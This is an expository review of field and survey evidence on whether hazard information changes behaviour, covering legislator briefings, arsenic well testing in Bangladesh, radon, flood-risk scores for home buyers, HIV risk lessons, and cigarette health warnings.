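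The flawed bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings criticized it. Its sponsor appealed for support during the floor debate, so it accounts for nearly half of the cosponsorships in the study. Only 21 legislators had a briefing on it, so the gap in the vote amounts to three or four people. Zelizer also chose to analyze this bill after the fact. Zelizer finds it reassuring that legislators hesitated over a bad bill, but the sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the debate, so they may have held back because of a fault that no longer existed.

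The briefings mainly affected legislators who often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with an average record of supporting the sponsor, 10.7% cosponsored after a briefing, compared with 5.1% without one. The briefing made little difference to those who rarely supported the sponsor. They may have trusted the information less, or they may have been so far from cosponsoring that a small change in their views wasn't enough.

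Zelizer argues that the briefings did more than tell legislators that the bills existed. Their effect was about the same for bills that reached a floor vote (5.8 points) as for those that didn't (5.2 points), even though everyone would eventually have heard of those that reached a vote. But only six bills reached the floor, so this comparison is weak evidence.

### Staff, lobbyists and colleagues

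The effect of information can depend on who provides it. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report an experiment in the same legislature a year later. They randomly assigned 29 legislators to a caucus staffer and 24 to a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues and knew the legislature well. Both messengers gave the same information face to face. The staffer raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for which bills each group heard about, but the campaigner did not raise it.

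Camp and colleagues think nonpartisan staff have more credibility than outside advocates. That is plausible, but there was only one person in each role, so the staffer may simply have been better at explaining bills.

In three further experiments, each with about 200 legislators, college lobbyists in a north-eastern state sent emails asking for tweets supporting education spending. A one-page research report made no detectable difference in the first two. In the third, nobody tweeted, whether or not they had received the email. Some offices had clearly read the messages, because they replied with form letters thanking the lobbyist for sharing a view. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by talking to the staff in the capitol building.

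Legislators also learn from each other. Many of those in Zelizer's study shared an office suite with a colleague, and over two years of experiments, the officemates of legislators who had a briefing also cosponsored more. The effect was nearly 80% as large as that of a briefing itself. It appeared only with bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators ask a colleague when they have to take a position. Zelizer (2019) concludes in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that persuading one member can also win over others.

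### Telling New Mexico legislators what voters wanted

The clearest evidence that information can change legislators' votes comes from an experiment that told them their constituents' opinions. In 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special summer session on the governor's spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

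The survey results showed legislators whether their districts supported the spending, but not whether it was a good idea. They gave legislators from supportive districts a reason to vote yes and those from hostile districts a reason to vote no, so they could change many votes without making the proposals more popular overall. As with the Czech charts of doctors' opinions, supplying a missing fact changed behaviour, in this case a fact about the voters who decide whether a legislator keeps the job.

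Zelizer's briefings covered the bills' content and mostly increased support among legislators already inclined to like them. Someone who wants legislators to act on a hazard might therefore do more by showing them that their own voters are worried than by explaining the hazard again. That depends on the voters being worried, because a survey showing indifference could have the opposite effect.

Legislators in New Mexico could have passed the results on to colleagues in the comparison group, which would have distorted the estimate. Coppock (2014) reanalysed the experiment in *Information Spillovers* to allow for this. According to Zelizer, Coppock found no consequential influence between legislators with similar ideologies. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for officemates, who choose to share a suite and tend to be friends.

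### Matching researchers with congressional offices

Scientists are often advised to build relationships with politicians, on the theory that legislators use research when someone they know provides it at the right moment. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a service based at Pennsylvania State University, tries to do this systematically. Its staff ask a congressional office what it is working on, find researchers in that field, train them in the rules on lobbying and arrange meetings. The researchers may then write a factsheet, give testimony or comment on a draft bill.

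*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that the team behind the service ran with 96 congressional offices in 2019. The team randomly gave some offices the service, for issues affecting children and families, and sent the rest publicly available research materials. They then surveyed the offices' staff and read every bill the offices introduced in the next six months.

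Staff in the offices with the service valued research 7% more as a way to understand issues. They didn't value it more for making specific policy decisions or defending positions they already held. These offices were no more likely to introduce a child and family bill overall, but about 23% more of them introduced one containing research language, and about 21% fewer introduced one without it.

The service changed stated beliefs and the wording of bills. Crowley and colleagues didn't report whether any of the bills passed or would do more for children. They also counted a bill as using research if it only called for a study, so a legislator could meet their definition without acting on any finding. Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, point out that the service aims to support what legislators already want to do, not to get them to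 introduce more bills. By that standard it worked, but it offers little to anyone trying to get legislators to start working on a hazard.

In a cheaper follow-up, Scott, Collier and colleagues selected about 4,000 state legislators on health committees and randomly assigned three-quarters of them to receive up to 75 emails between March 2020 and March 2021. Each email linked to a short research summary on a subject such as mask wearing or drug use during the pandemic, and the legislator could reply directly to the researcher. The comparison group received no emails.

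Legislators who received the emails published 24% more social media posts that mentioned COVID-19 and used research language (confidence interval 4% to 48%). That was 789 extra posts, or roughly one for every four legislators after more than a year of emails. The researchers used software to search for about 200 phrases, such as "data shows", and didn't check whether the posts were accurate, so a post that misquoted a trial would still have counted. They also didn't measure bills or votes.

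### How Danish councillors read a table

In all these field experiments, legislators could ignore the information, and the researchers rarely knew how legislators interpreted it. Survey experiments can measure interpretation directly. In November 2014, Danish researchers invited all 2,445 of the country's city councillors to take part in one, and 954 did. The councillors saw made-up figures on how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with two schools, and had to say which school did better. To answer correctly, they had to do some arithmetic to compare the shares of satisfied parents, which were 84% at one school and 75% at the other.

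When the labels were "School A" and "School B", about three-quarters of the councillors got the answer right, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same numbers for a public school and a private school. People in Denmark, as elsewhere, disagree about whether private organisations should provide public services, and these councillors' answers depended on their opinions on that question. In this version and a similar one on road maintenance, an estimated 84–98% of those with the strongest views were right when the figures supported their views, compared with 38–61% when they didn't. A sample of ordinary Danes showed a broadly similar bias.

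The researchers expected more evidence to overwhelm the bias. In another experiment, they gave councillors figures on how many patients public and private centres had successfully treated, for one, three or five kinds of injury. The better centre always had a success rate of about 83%, and the other about 75%. When one set of figures favoured the private centre, the strongest supporters of private services were 28 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than the strongest supporters of public services. With five sets, the gap was 50 points.

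When the public centre did better, the gap also seemed to grow, but that could have been chance. In both cases, the extra figures mainly helped councillors who already agreed with the answer. Those who disagreed did about as badly as before, so there is no firm evidence that the extra figures made anyone's answers worse.

Motivated reasoning is the obvious explanation, although a councillor who knew of many good public schools might have relied on that knowledge instead of the table. The researchers think this second explanation is less likely, because they had asked the councillors to judge only by the figures shown. Christensen and Moynihan, who also study motivated reasoning in politicians, describe another form of it, in which people accept unwelcome information but decide that it isn't very important.

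These results seem to conflict with Zelizer's, where one page of information changed what legislators did. One reason is that Zelizer deliberately chose issues with support in both parties, so few legislators had a reason to resist the briefings, while the Danish researchers chose an issue on which councillors had strong opinions. The settings also differ. A councillor filling in a survey about an imaginary school loses nothing by getting the answer wrong and has nobody to ask for help, whereas a legislator can question the person giving the briefing and may have to defend a bad bill to voters after cosponsoring it.

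On the other hand, the Danish councillors had to look at the figures and give an answer, whereas a busy legislator can avoid unwelcome evidence. In real decisions, legislators might therefore misread evidence less but neglect it more. To combine the strengths of both designs, researchers would need a field experiment in which staff give legislators solid evidence on a bill that divides the parties.

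### Why an informed legislator may still not act

Legislators tend to favour bills from their own party for reasons beyond the bills' content. Zelizer found that, among legislators equally distant in ideology from a bill's sponsor, those from the other party were less likely to support the bill. When a group of new members from both parties discussed randomly chosen bills, support for those bills rose, especially across party lines, and this gap nearly disappeared. Zelizer suggests that legislators had been less sure what the other party's bills would do.

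American parties also rely on different research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined about 49,000 congressional committee documents, as well as reports from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Only 5–6% of the cited papers were cited by both sides, about half the share expected if party made no difference.

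The gap also appears when the parties work on the same issue. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each wrote about the minimum wage. One mostly cited research on who gains from it, and the other mostly cited research on job losses. Of the 62 papers they cited between them, they had one in common.

Trust may be part of the reason. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in and around government, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Furnas and colleagues also mention that scientists, who are mostly Democrats, may do more research on questions that interest Democrats. Citations are an imperfect measure of what legislators know, because the committee documents include witness statements, and a paper can be cited in one without any legislator reading it.

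In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) looked at the papers that both parties cite. These were common in subjects such as taxation, drug prices and the cost of health care, and scarce in environmental governance and social inequality. In computer science, the two parties shared only 20–25% as many papers as would be expected by chance, compared with about half in economics and energy. The shared papers were also older on average, so both parties may take up research only after it has had time to accumulate support, and a warning about a new danger has not had that time.

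Constituents can also hold a legislator back, as the New Mexico experiment implies. A legislator who is convinced that a policy is needed may still vote against it because voters object. But voters may be easier to persuade than some legislators assume. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler arranged for state legislators to write to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue. The letters moved those constituents' opinions towards the legislator's position.

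Many bills never come to a vote, regardless of how many legislators support them. Ten of the 16 bills in Zelizer's first experiment died in committee, usually because of their cost. The scholarship bill probably failed for the same reason, since few politicians want to be seen opposing scholarships for future officers. Briefing every legislator would not have saved it unless the people who controlled the budget and the agenda had changed their minds.

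A legislator also needs someone to find and check information in time to use it. The state Zelizer studied once had a joint committee on veterans' affairs, which held hearings and worked with the department responsible for veterans. The legislature abolished it in a wider reorganisation. In the next two-year term, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, with no similar fall for other bills. Other things may have changed at the same time, but one would expect such a drop if members had depended on the committee to understand the bills.

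Legislators seem to feel the lack of such help. Scott, Collier and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of state legislators valued research highly, but fewer than a quarter said they had access to good research. Everyone interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* thought that creating and expanding independent research agencies would do the most to increase the use of evidence. One wished academics would get in touch more often, so that ideas for bills came from evidence rather than lobbyists.

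## Arsenic, radon and flood risk: hazard information for households

A family that learns its well contains arsenic can switch to a neighbour's well the same day, if a neighbour has a safe one, whereas a legislator who accepts a briefing still needs colleagues and money to act on it.

### Testing wells in Bangladesh

Millions of families in rural Bangladesh drink from shallow tube wells, narrow pipes with a hand pump on top. These wells protect people from the bacteria in ponds and rivers, but many draw up arsenic, a natural poison with no taste, smell or colour. Tests in 1998 suggested that about 20 million people were drinking water with more arsenic than the government's limit of 50 micrograms per litre. The next year the government and foreign donors began a campaign to test more than five million wells and persuade people to stop drinking from the unsafe ones.

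Arsenic levels vary so much over short distances that one family's well can be unsafe while the well next door is fine. In *Can information alone change behavior?*, Madajewicz, Pfaff and colleagues (2007) used this variation to study households in Araihazar, Bangladesh. Their team went door to door telling households the arsenic level in their own well. Because the level was unrelated to a household's other characteristics, families with unsafe wells could be compared with families with safe ones almost as if the wells had been assigned at random. Learning that a well was unsafe raised the probability of switching to another within a year by 37 percentage points. Those who switched spent 15 times as long fetching water, though many had started with a pump beside the house, so their initial fetching time was short.

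Madajewicz and colleagues found that the media taught people about arsenic as well as the home visits did, and more cheaply. But general warnings did not lead people to change wells unless they also had a test result for their own well.

Lucas, Cabral and Colford (2011), in *Dissemination of Drinking Water Contamination Data to Consumers*, reviewed studies of well testing. In one from the Araihazar research programme, 60% of people with unsafe wells and 14% of those with safe wells had switched wells after 6 to 12 months, compared with 8% in neighbouring areas outside the programme. Other surveys found large differences in switching between programmes.

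| Programme | Switched from unsafe wells | Switched from safe wells |
|---|---|---|
| Araihazar programme, after 6–12 months | 60% | 14% |
| Araihazar programme, survey of 6,500 households | 65% | 15% |
| Araihazar programme, after two years | 58% | 17% |
| Testing by UNICEF, the UN children's agency | 38% | not given |
| Trial of two ways to explain the result, after nine months | 34% | 8% |
| National testing next to the Araihazar programme | 27% | not given |

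Chen, van Geen and colleagues (2007), in *Reduction in Urinary Arsenic Levels in Response to Arsenic Mitigation Efforts*, think people in the Araihazar programme switched wells more often because the researchers stayed in the area and kept repeating the message. The programme also installed 50 deep community wells, so information alone does not explain its two-year results. However, urine tests gave the researchers better evidence than people's own reports. Arsenic in the urine fell by 46% among people who switched to a well known to be safe.

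Lucas and colleagues judged the overall evidence for water testing to be weak. They found only six studies with a comparison group, and only one, in New Delhi, randomly assigned some households to get no test result. That trial tested for faecal bacteria, and the rise in water purification was too small to distinguish from zero. For arsenic, the main worry is that people with safe and unsafe wells may differ in other ways, but it is hard to think of a difference that would make over half of those with unsafe wells change wells while most of those with safe wells did not.

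### Distance, presentation and price

Distance makes a large difference to whether people switch to a safe well. According to *Well-Switching to Reduce Arsenic Exposure in Bangladesh*, fewer than 30% switch when the nearest one is more than 100 metres away. *A cluster-based randomized controlled trial promoting community participation in arsenic mitigation efforts* compared local testers with outsiders. In villages where fewer than 60% of wells were contaminated, 74% of households with a local tester switched to safe water, as did 72% of those with an outsider. In villages with more contamination, only 35% switched. Of those who stayed with an unsafe well, 57% said a safe one was too far away, 20% said their family owned the well they used, and 11% said neighbours with safe wells didn't want to share.

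The villages with the worst contamination therefore responded least to news of it. This makes sense if people need a safe well nearby in order to respond. If the size of the danger determined their response, these villages would have responded most.

Adding detail to the result did not help. Bennear, Tarozzi and colleagues (2013) told every household in a randomised trial its well's arsenic level and whether it exceeded the national limit. In half of the villages, they also explained that less arsenic is always safer, even below the limit. Households in those villages switched wells slightly less often. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a big benefit. A family whose well is over the limit may only need to know that it should stop drinking from it.

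Charging for tests excludes many people who might have responded to the results. In a trial in 112 villages, reported by Tarozzi, Maertens and colleagues in 2021, only about a quarter of households bought a test at roughly 60 US cents. About a third of the buyers with unsafe wells then switched wells. That share nearly doubled when the seller attached a metal placard to the pump showing the result, or when neighbours agreed in advance to share any safe wells.

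A placard may help because people forget. When Balasubramanya, Pfaff and colleagues returned in 2008 to households they had interviewed in 2005, 22% could not recall their test result, and some of these had stayed at unsafe wells or moved away from safe ones. Most of the earlier switching had lasted, though, and enough other households had since switched to double the total. Huhmann and colleagues (2019) followed people for longer and found that those with high-arsenic wells were seven times as likely as others to switch in the first two years and remained more likely to do so over the following decade. But their average exposure stayed almost three times that of people whose wells had been clean throughout.

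*Low-cost informational intervention reduced drinking water arsenic exposure in Bangladesh* (2023) cites a survey in which about 17 million people were still drinking water with arsenic above the national limit.

### Less arsenic, more bacteria

Some families who gave up a contaminated well had no safe well nearby. They used ponds and other surface water, or carried water home from a distance and stored it, which can let bacteria in. Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, estimate that switching away from contaminated wells killed children. They compared families in the same villages with and without arsenic in their nearest well. The two groups had almost the same rate of child deaths before 1999, but after 2000 the rate was 46% higher among families with contaminated wells.

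A family with a deep tube well nearby could avoid both arsenic and bacteria. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the researchers report that child deaths did not measurably rise among families with many deep wells within 400 metres, but rose sharply among those with none.

This evidence is fairly strong for a study without random assignment. Arsenic itself is a less likely cause of the child deaths, because it was already in the wells before 1999, when death rates were equal, and the campaign reduced exposure to it. Rahman, Sohel and colleagues (2013) investigated the link between arsenic and child deaths in another part of Bangladesh. The pattern with deep wells also fits bacteria as the cause.

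The campaign probably harmed children where the alternatives were bad, but the size of the harm is uncertain. The researchers tested the water in 2009, so they had to infer what each family had been drinking years earlier. Villages that received deep wells may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The 46% figure comes from one set of subdistricts where almost everyone had abandoned contaminated wells, and it may not apply to places like Araihazar, where many people moved to another tube well nearby.

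Buchmann and colleagues go further and ask whether officials should keep discouraging the use of shallow wells with arsenic, at least for young children. They found no measurable effect of arsenic on adult lifespan, but Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research that links it to adult deaths. That makes the suggestion much more doubtful than the warning about bacteria. A safer lesson is to test wells and provide a clean alternative at the same time.

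### Radon in American homes

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can build up inside houses, where it raises the risk of lung cancer. As with arsenic, people can't detect it without a test. American health agencies have publicised the danger since the 1980s, and a cheap kit will measure it. Yet according to *Factors Associated with Residential Radon Testing Intentions* (2009), although people were aware of radon, only 8–15% had tested their homes or considered doing so.

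Even a successful testing campaign led to few repairs. In early 1988, a television station in Washington, DC, ran a series about radon while a supermarket chain sold cut-price test kits. Doyle, McClelland and colleagues (1991), in *Protective Responses to Household Risk*, reported that people bought more than 100,000 kits but sent only 55% of them to the laboratory. About 1% of the people who tested then did anything to reduce their radon. Many of the others must have had low readings and no reason to act, so the rate among people with high readings was higher, but still poor.

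In Bangladesh, a tester came to the house, and a safer well was often a short walk away. American homeowners had to buy a radon kit, leave it in place, post it and wait for the result. If the reading was high, they had to pay a contractor to install pipes and a fan. Both groups could get a reading for their own home. People in the DNA trials could get personal results too, and they also changed little. A personal result does not seem to be enough when the remedy is expensive or hard to keep up.

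Neil Weinstein and Peter Sandman used radon to develop a theory of how people come to protect themselves. *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1992) distinguishes seven stages: being unaware of a hazard, hearing of it but not seeing it as a personal concern, considering what to do, deciding not to act, deciding to act, acting, and, for some precautions, keeping them up. People can stop at any stage, and the model's main claim is that different things hold them back at different stages. A homeowner who is still undecided may need to hear that radon is common in the area, while one who has already decided to test may only need to know where to get a kit.

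Weinstein, Sandman and two colleagues tested this claim in Columbus, Ohio, with 1,897 homeowners who were either undecided about testing for radon or had decided to test but not yet ordered a kit. *The Precaution Adoption Process Model*, by Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, describes the experiment. Everyone watched a general video about radon. The researchers then randomly assigned people to watch a video on the high risk of radon in local homes, a video on how easy testing is, both, or neither.

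Among people who had already decided to test, about 33% ordered a kit after the how-to video, compared with 10% after the risk video and 8% with neither, so more information about the danger barely helped them. Among the undecided, about 42% at least decided to test after the risk video, compared with about 36% after the how-to video and 19% with neither. The how-to video was therefore the only one that helped both groups.

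The experiment is good evidence that a warning can stop being useful once people accept it. It is weaker evidence about the many Americans who had never thought about radon, because it didn't include them. It also measured only orders for kits, and the Washington campaign showed that households can buy kits without ever using them.

### Flood scores for home buyers

Protecting a house from floods can be expensive, but someone who hasn't bought yet can choose a different one. In late 2020 Redfin, an American property website and estate agency, began showing flood-risk scores to a random share of its users. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 17.5 million people. Fairweather works for Redfin, and another of the four researchers works for it on contract.

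Users in the treatment group saw a flood risk score for each home, from 1 (minimal) to 10 (extreme), along with its chance of flooding over 30 years, the length of a typical mortgage. The score came from First Street Foundation, a non-profit whose model includes heavy rain and future climate change, which the government's flood maps omit. It appeared about two-thirds of the way down the page, and users couldn't filter searches by it. The comparison group saw the same pages without a score.

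After two months, people who had been looking at risky homes were viewing homes with 12% less flood risk than those viewed by similar people in the comparison group. For users who started with extremely risky homes, Redfin reports a difference of 7% in the first week and 25% after nine weeks or more. Part of that increase may be because the users still searching by then differed from those who had stopped. People who had been viewing safer homes hardly changed their searches.

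Showing users flood scores did not change how likely they were to tour a home, make an offer or buy. But among users who had been browsing high-risk homes, those shown the scores made offers on homes with flood scores about 57% lower than those chosen by users who weren't, and they made those offers 7% sooner. Users shown the scores also bought homes with lower flood risk. They kept to the same price, size and number of bedrooms but gave up some convenience for walking and cycling.

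The effect on searches was large in postcode areas where flood risk varied widely between houses, and absent where all the houses had similar scores. This resembles the result from Bangladesh, where people switched wells much more often if some nearby wells were safe. Buyers give up little when they can avoid the danger by choosing a house a few streets away.

Users in Republican and Democratic counties responded about equally, even though Americans' opinions on climate change depend heavily on party. However, the researchers knew only how each county voted, not how each user voted. A flood score is about one house, and a buyer who ignores it may have to pay for the damage. People can also use the score without taking a view on what causes climate change.

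Owners have less reason than buyers to welcome a bad flood score, because buyers can look elsewhere while owners can do little with the information except worry about their home's value. Fairweather and colleagues cite an online experiment in which homeowners who had underestimated their flood risk did not change their minds after seeing the true figure, even though it came from the same model.

The scores also affected sale prices. By chance, some homes had more viewers who were shown the scores than others did. From this variation, Fairweather and colleagues estimate that a high-risk home would sell for about $7,000 (1.7%) less if every Redfin viewer in the experiment saw its score. Since those viewers made up only 8% of the market, the researchers scale this up to a fall of $85,000 (21%) if all buyers saw the scores. This relies on the strong assumption that each additional informed buyer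 lowers the price by the same amount. A sale price depends on the highest bidders, so a few who don't mind the risk could keep it high.

The experiment shows that information protected the people who received it, but the risky houses remain, and other people bought many of them. Total flood damage falls only if the new owners are better prepared, or if lower prices discourage building in dangerous places.

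### Laying infants on their backs

For decades, many doctors and childcare books advised parents to lay infants face down to sleep. Research then linked this position to sudden infant death syndrome, in which an apparently healthy baby dies without explanation. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues concluded in 2005 that a systematic review could have identified the danger by 1970. Parents lacked this information because experts hadn't combined the existing evidence.

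British health authorities reversed their advice on infant sleeping position in 1991, and American authorities launched a national campaign in 1994. In a yearly American telephone survey, the share of infants laid on their backs to sleep rose from less than a fifth in the early 1990s to about three-quarters in the late 2000s. The recorded rate of sudden infant death roughly halved over the 1990s.

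Nobody randomly assigned the advice, and part of the later decline reflects doctors recording similar deaths under other causes, such as suffocation. But deaths fell in several countries soon after each changed its advice, and something else is unlikely to have caused the drop each time.

Parents had to put the baby down anyway, so using the safer sleeping position took no extra money or time. They couldn't see that it worked, since nearly all infants survive in either position. But health officials saw infant deaths fall nationally within a few years, which gave them good reason to keep repeating the advice. Nurses also changed how they laid newborns down in hospital, so many parents had an example to copy as well as a leaflet.

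### HIV risk and older partners in Kenya

*Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (Dupas, 2011) compared two kinds of information in 328 Kenyan primary schools. Teachers in a randomly chosen half of the schools received training in the national HIV curriculum, which taught pupils to abstain from sex until marriage. In 71 schools, also chosen randomly, a visitor from a charity spent 40 minutes with the final-year class, where the average age was about 15. The visitor showed a short film about older men who pursue schoolgirls, then wrote the HIV rates for a nearby city on the blackboard. About 4% of males aged 15–19 had the virus, compared with 28% of men in their late twenties and 32% of men in their thirties. Before the visit, only 29% of the girls knew that men over 25 were more likely to be infected than teenage boys.

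Dupas used pregnancy as a sign of unprotected sex, since people often misreport their sexual behaviour. Within a year, 5.4% of girls in the comparison schools had started childbearing. The visit reduced that share by 1.5 percentage points, or 28%, although the estimate is imprecise. Pregnancies with men more than five years older fell by an estimated 62%, while pregnancies with boys nearer the girls' own age did not rise. The teacher training improved pupils' scores on HIV questions but had no detectable effect on pregnancy.

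Dupas's explanation is that the curriculum offered girls only abstinence, while the figures on the blackboard showed them which relationships were most dangerous. More girls in the visited schools later reported having had sex, but they also reported more condom use. The study did not measure HIV infections, so it can't show how many the visit prevented. The data on partners' ages come from only 134 girls.

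A later trial, reported in *Risk Information, Risk Salience, and Adolescent Sexual Behavior* (Dupas, Huillery and Seban, 2017), makes the explanation less certain. It involved girls in 318 schools in Cameroon. Some classes had a general lesson on HIV, from their school's staff or an outside expert, and others had the lesson with the figures on older men added. A fourth group only filled in an anonymous questionnaire about HIV and their own behaviour, which gave them no information. All four approaches reduced pregnancies, by an average of 2.9 percentage points from 9.5%. Adding the figures on older men to the general lesson did not reduce pregnancies further, and the questionnaire worked as well as the lessons.

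The researchers suggest that the questions made girls think about the risk and decide on a plan. Something similar may have happened in Kenya, where the visit also began with a questionnaire and included a film. That could explain why there were fewer pregnancies overall, but it doesn't easily explain why the drop was concentrated among pregnancies with older men. The lessons in Cameroon covered condoms and faithfulness as well as abstinence, so even girls who never saw the figures on older men had heard of more than one way to protect themselves.

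## Cigarettes, CFCs and toxic releases: hazard findings that changed laws and firms

A family in Bangladesh that learned its well was unsafe usually had to find other water itself. Research on cigarettes, the ozone layer and factory pollution led some people to protect themselves, but it also led governments to pass laws and companies to change their products. Those changes protected many people who never heard of the research, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from public understanding.

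### Cigarettes before and after 1964

More than a decade before the 1964 Surgeon General's report, Americans heard that smoking might cause lung cancer. A medical journal published strong evidence in 1950, and *Reader's Digest* spread the news in 1952 with "Cancer by the Carton". In two Gallup polls in 1954, at least 82% of Americans had heard of such findings, but only 41% thought smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer.

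On Saturday 11 January 1964, the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, released an expert committee's conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Aizer and Stroud (2010) recount in *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health* that Terry chose a Saturday to limit the effect on the stock market and get the news into the Sunday papers. Cigarette companies couldn't easily call the committee biased, because the industry had approved its members, according to a *Life* article reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.

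The table combines poll results from *Trends in Public Beliefs, Attitudes, and Opinions About Smoking*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, with yearly figures from the CDC's *Consumption Data*.

| Year | Adults who thought smoking causes lung cancer | Cigarettes per adult that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 41% | 3,546 |
| 1958 | 44% | 3,953 |
| 1964 | 66% | 4,194 |
| 1966 | 66% | 4,287 |
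| 1971 | 71% | 4,037 |
| 1978 | 81% | 3,970 |
| 1987 | 87% | 3,197 |

The 1964 and 1966 surveys used a different question from the others, so the jump between 1958 and 1964 is only approximate. The surveys also give no separate figures for smokers before 1964, when 53% of smokers and 75% of nonsmokers accepted the link, so nobody can say how many smokers changed their minds because of the committee's conclusion. Smokers could also accept that smoking is dangerous without accepting that their own smoking was. In 1986, 49% of smokers still thought a person would have to smoke at least ten cigarettes a day to damage their health, although smoking fewer is also harmful.

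Consumption fell by about 9% between 1952 and 1954, during the first cancer scare, then rose to a peak of 4,345 cigarettes per adult in 1963, or about 12 a day. It fell by 3.5% in 1964, but by 1966 it had regained more than half of that loss. In 1973 it was still only 5% below the peak. After that it fell almost every year, to 1,814 in 2004.

Cigarette consumption rose by 21% from 1954 to 1966, even as the share of people who believed smoking was linked to lung cancer rose by 25 percentage points. Consumption then fell by 21% from 1971 to 1987, while that share rose by 16 points. Neither comparison shows the effect of information, because other influences on smoking were also changing. Women, for example, had been taking up smoking in growing numbers since the Second World War, and might have smoked even more without the health news.

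### Filters, low tar and doubt

Six cigarette makers responded to the first scare by setting up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, which let them call for more research instead of action. *Why Do Europeans Smoke More than Americans?* (Cutler and Glaeser, 2009) credits the industry's advertising and its own research claiming that cigarettes were harmless with overcoming the bad publicity. That is plausible, but consumption also recovered after 1964, so part of the 1950s recovery may have been smokers returning to an addictive habit once the news faded.

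The companies also offered smokers cigarettes that seemed safer. Filtered brands grew from 1% of the market in 1952 to 38% in 1957, and low-tar brands from 4% in 1970 to 56% in 1981. In a 1980 survey, 36% of smokers said they knew or thought that low-tar cigarettes had been proven not to raise the risk of disease significantly above a nonsmoker's. But there was no conclusive evidence that these brands reduced overall deaths, and smokers who get less nicotine from each cigarette tend to smoke more or inhale more deeply.

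Many of these smokers had accepted the warning, worried about it and switched brands, believing this would protect them. The companies had encouraged this mistaken belief. Further warnings about lung cancer would not have corrected it unless smokers were also told that switching was a poor substitute for quitting.

### Who cut down

Better-educated people responded first to Terry's announcement. Aizer and Stroud studied about 50,000 pregnant women who attended 12 American hospitals between 1959 and 1966. Before the announcement, 47% of the women smoked, and those who hadn't finished high school were about 5 percentage points more likely to smoke than those who had. By 1966 the gap was close to 10 points. The average number of cigarettes smoked hardly changed, because the less educated women smoked more as the others cut down.

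Blood tests for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, showed the same growing gap, so the women were not just giving more acceptable answers. Differences in income and cognitive test scores did not explain the gap. However, when Aizer and Stroud followed the same women from one pregnancy to the next, the share who smoked fell by a similar amount in both groups, although the high-school graduates reduced the number of cigarettes they smoked by twice as much. The smoking histories in *Education, Information, and Smoking Decisions* also show smoking falling earliest and most among college graduates, but the decline began after 1950 and, as Aizer and Stroud note, there was no sudden change in 1964.

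Access to the news doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for less educated people. *Smoking, Information, and Education* (2024) examines smoking in Britain after the Royal College of Physicians published a similar warning in 1962. People with more schooling cut their smoking, but owning a television or reading newspapers made no difference.

Friends and neighbours may have mattered more. In American cities where educated people lived apart from the less educated, four extra years of schooling was associated with a further drop of nearly 4 percentage points in smoking after 1964. In more mixed cities, the difference was less than 1 point. Educated women in segregated cities may have heard more about the danger from each other, or found it easier to quit when the people around them were quitting.

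The gap took decades to narrow. Among pregnant women, each extra year of schooling was associated with 0.21 fewer cigarettes a day in 1969, 0.48 fewer in 1980 and 0.14 fewer in 2006. Aizer and Stroud attribute the narrowing to knowledge gradually reaching the less educated. Prices may also have contributed, since Cutler and Glaeser cite evidence that poorer smokers respond more strongly to price increases.

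### Information compared with taxes and bans

The first federal measures after Terry's announcement were attempts to inform people. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* notes that Terry's committee had called for "appropriate remedial action" without naming any. Eleven days later the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, proposed warnings on packets and advertisements. In 1965 Congress replaced this proposal with a mild caution on packets only. The Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco* describes as naive the early faith that informed children wouldn't start smoking and informed adults would quit.

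*Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, another chapter of the 1989 report, reviews attempts to measure each policy's effect. The table lists those results beside the price estimates Cutler and Glaeser collected.

| Influence | Estimated effect on consumption | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Major health news, such as the 1964 announcement | 3–8% lower that year | Often faded quickly |
| Free anti-smoking broadcasts, 1967–70 | From no effect to 14% lower | Studies disagree |
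| Ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, 1971 | Slightly lower or higher | The free broadcasts ended too |
| A 10% rise in price | About 3–8% lower | Estimates vary with the method |
| Smoke-free laws | Lower where laws are strict | Falling demand may lead to the laws |

A major health announcement therefore had about the same effect as a 10% price rise, but the effect of a price rise lasts as long as the price stays up. The free anti-smoking broadcasts that stations had to air to balance cigarette advertisements were also information. By one 1972 estimate, they reduced yearly consumption by 531 cigarettes per adult, while the advertisements increased it by only 95. If those figures are right, banning the advertisements also ended a campaign that reduced smoking by more than the advertisements increased it.

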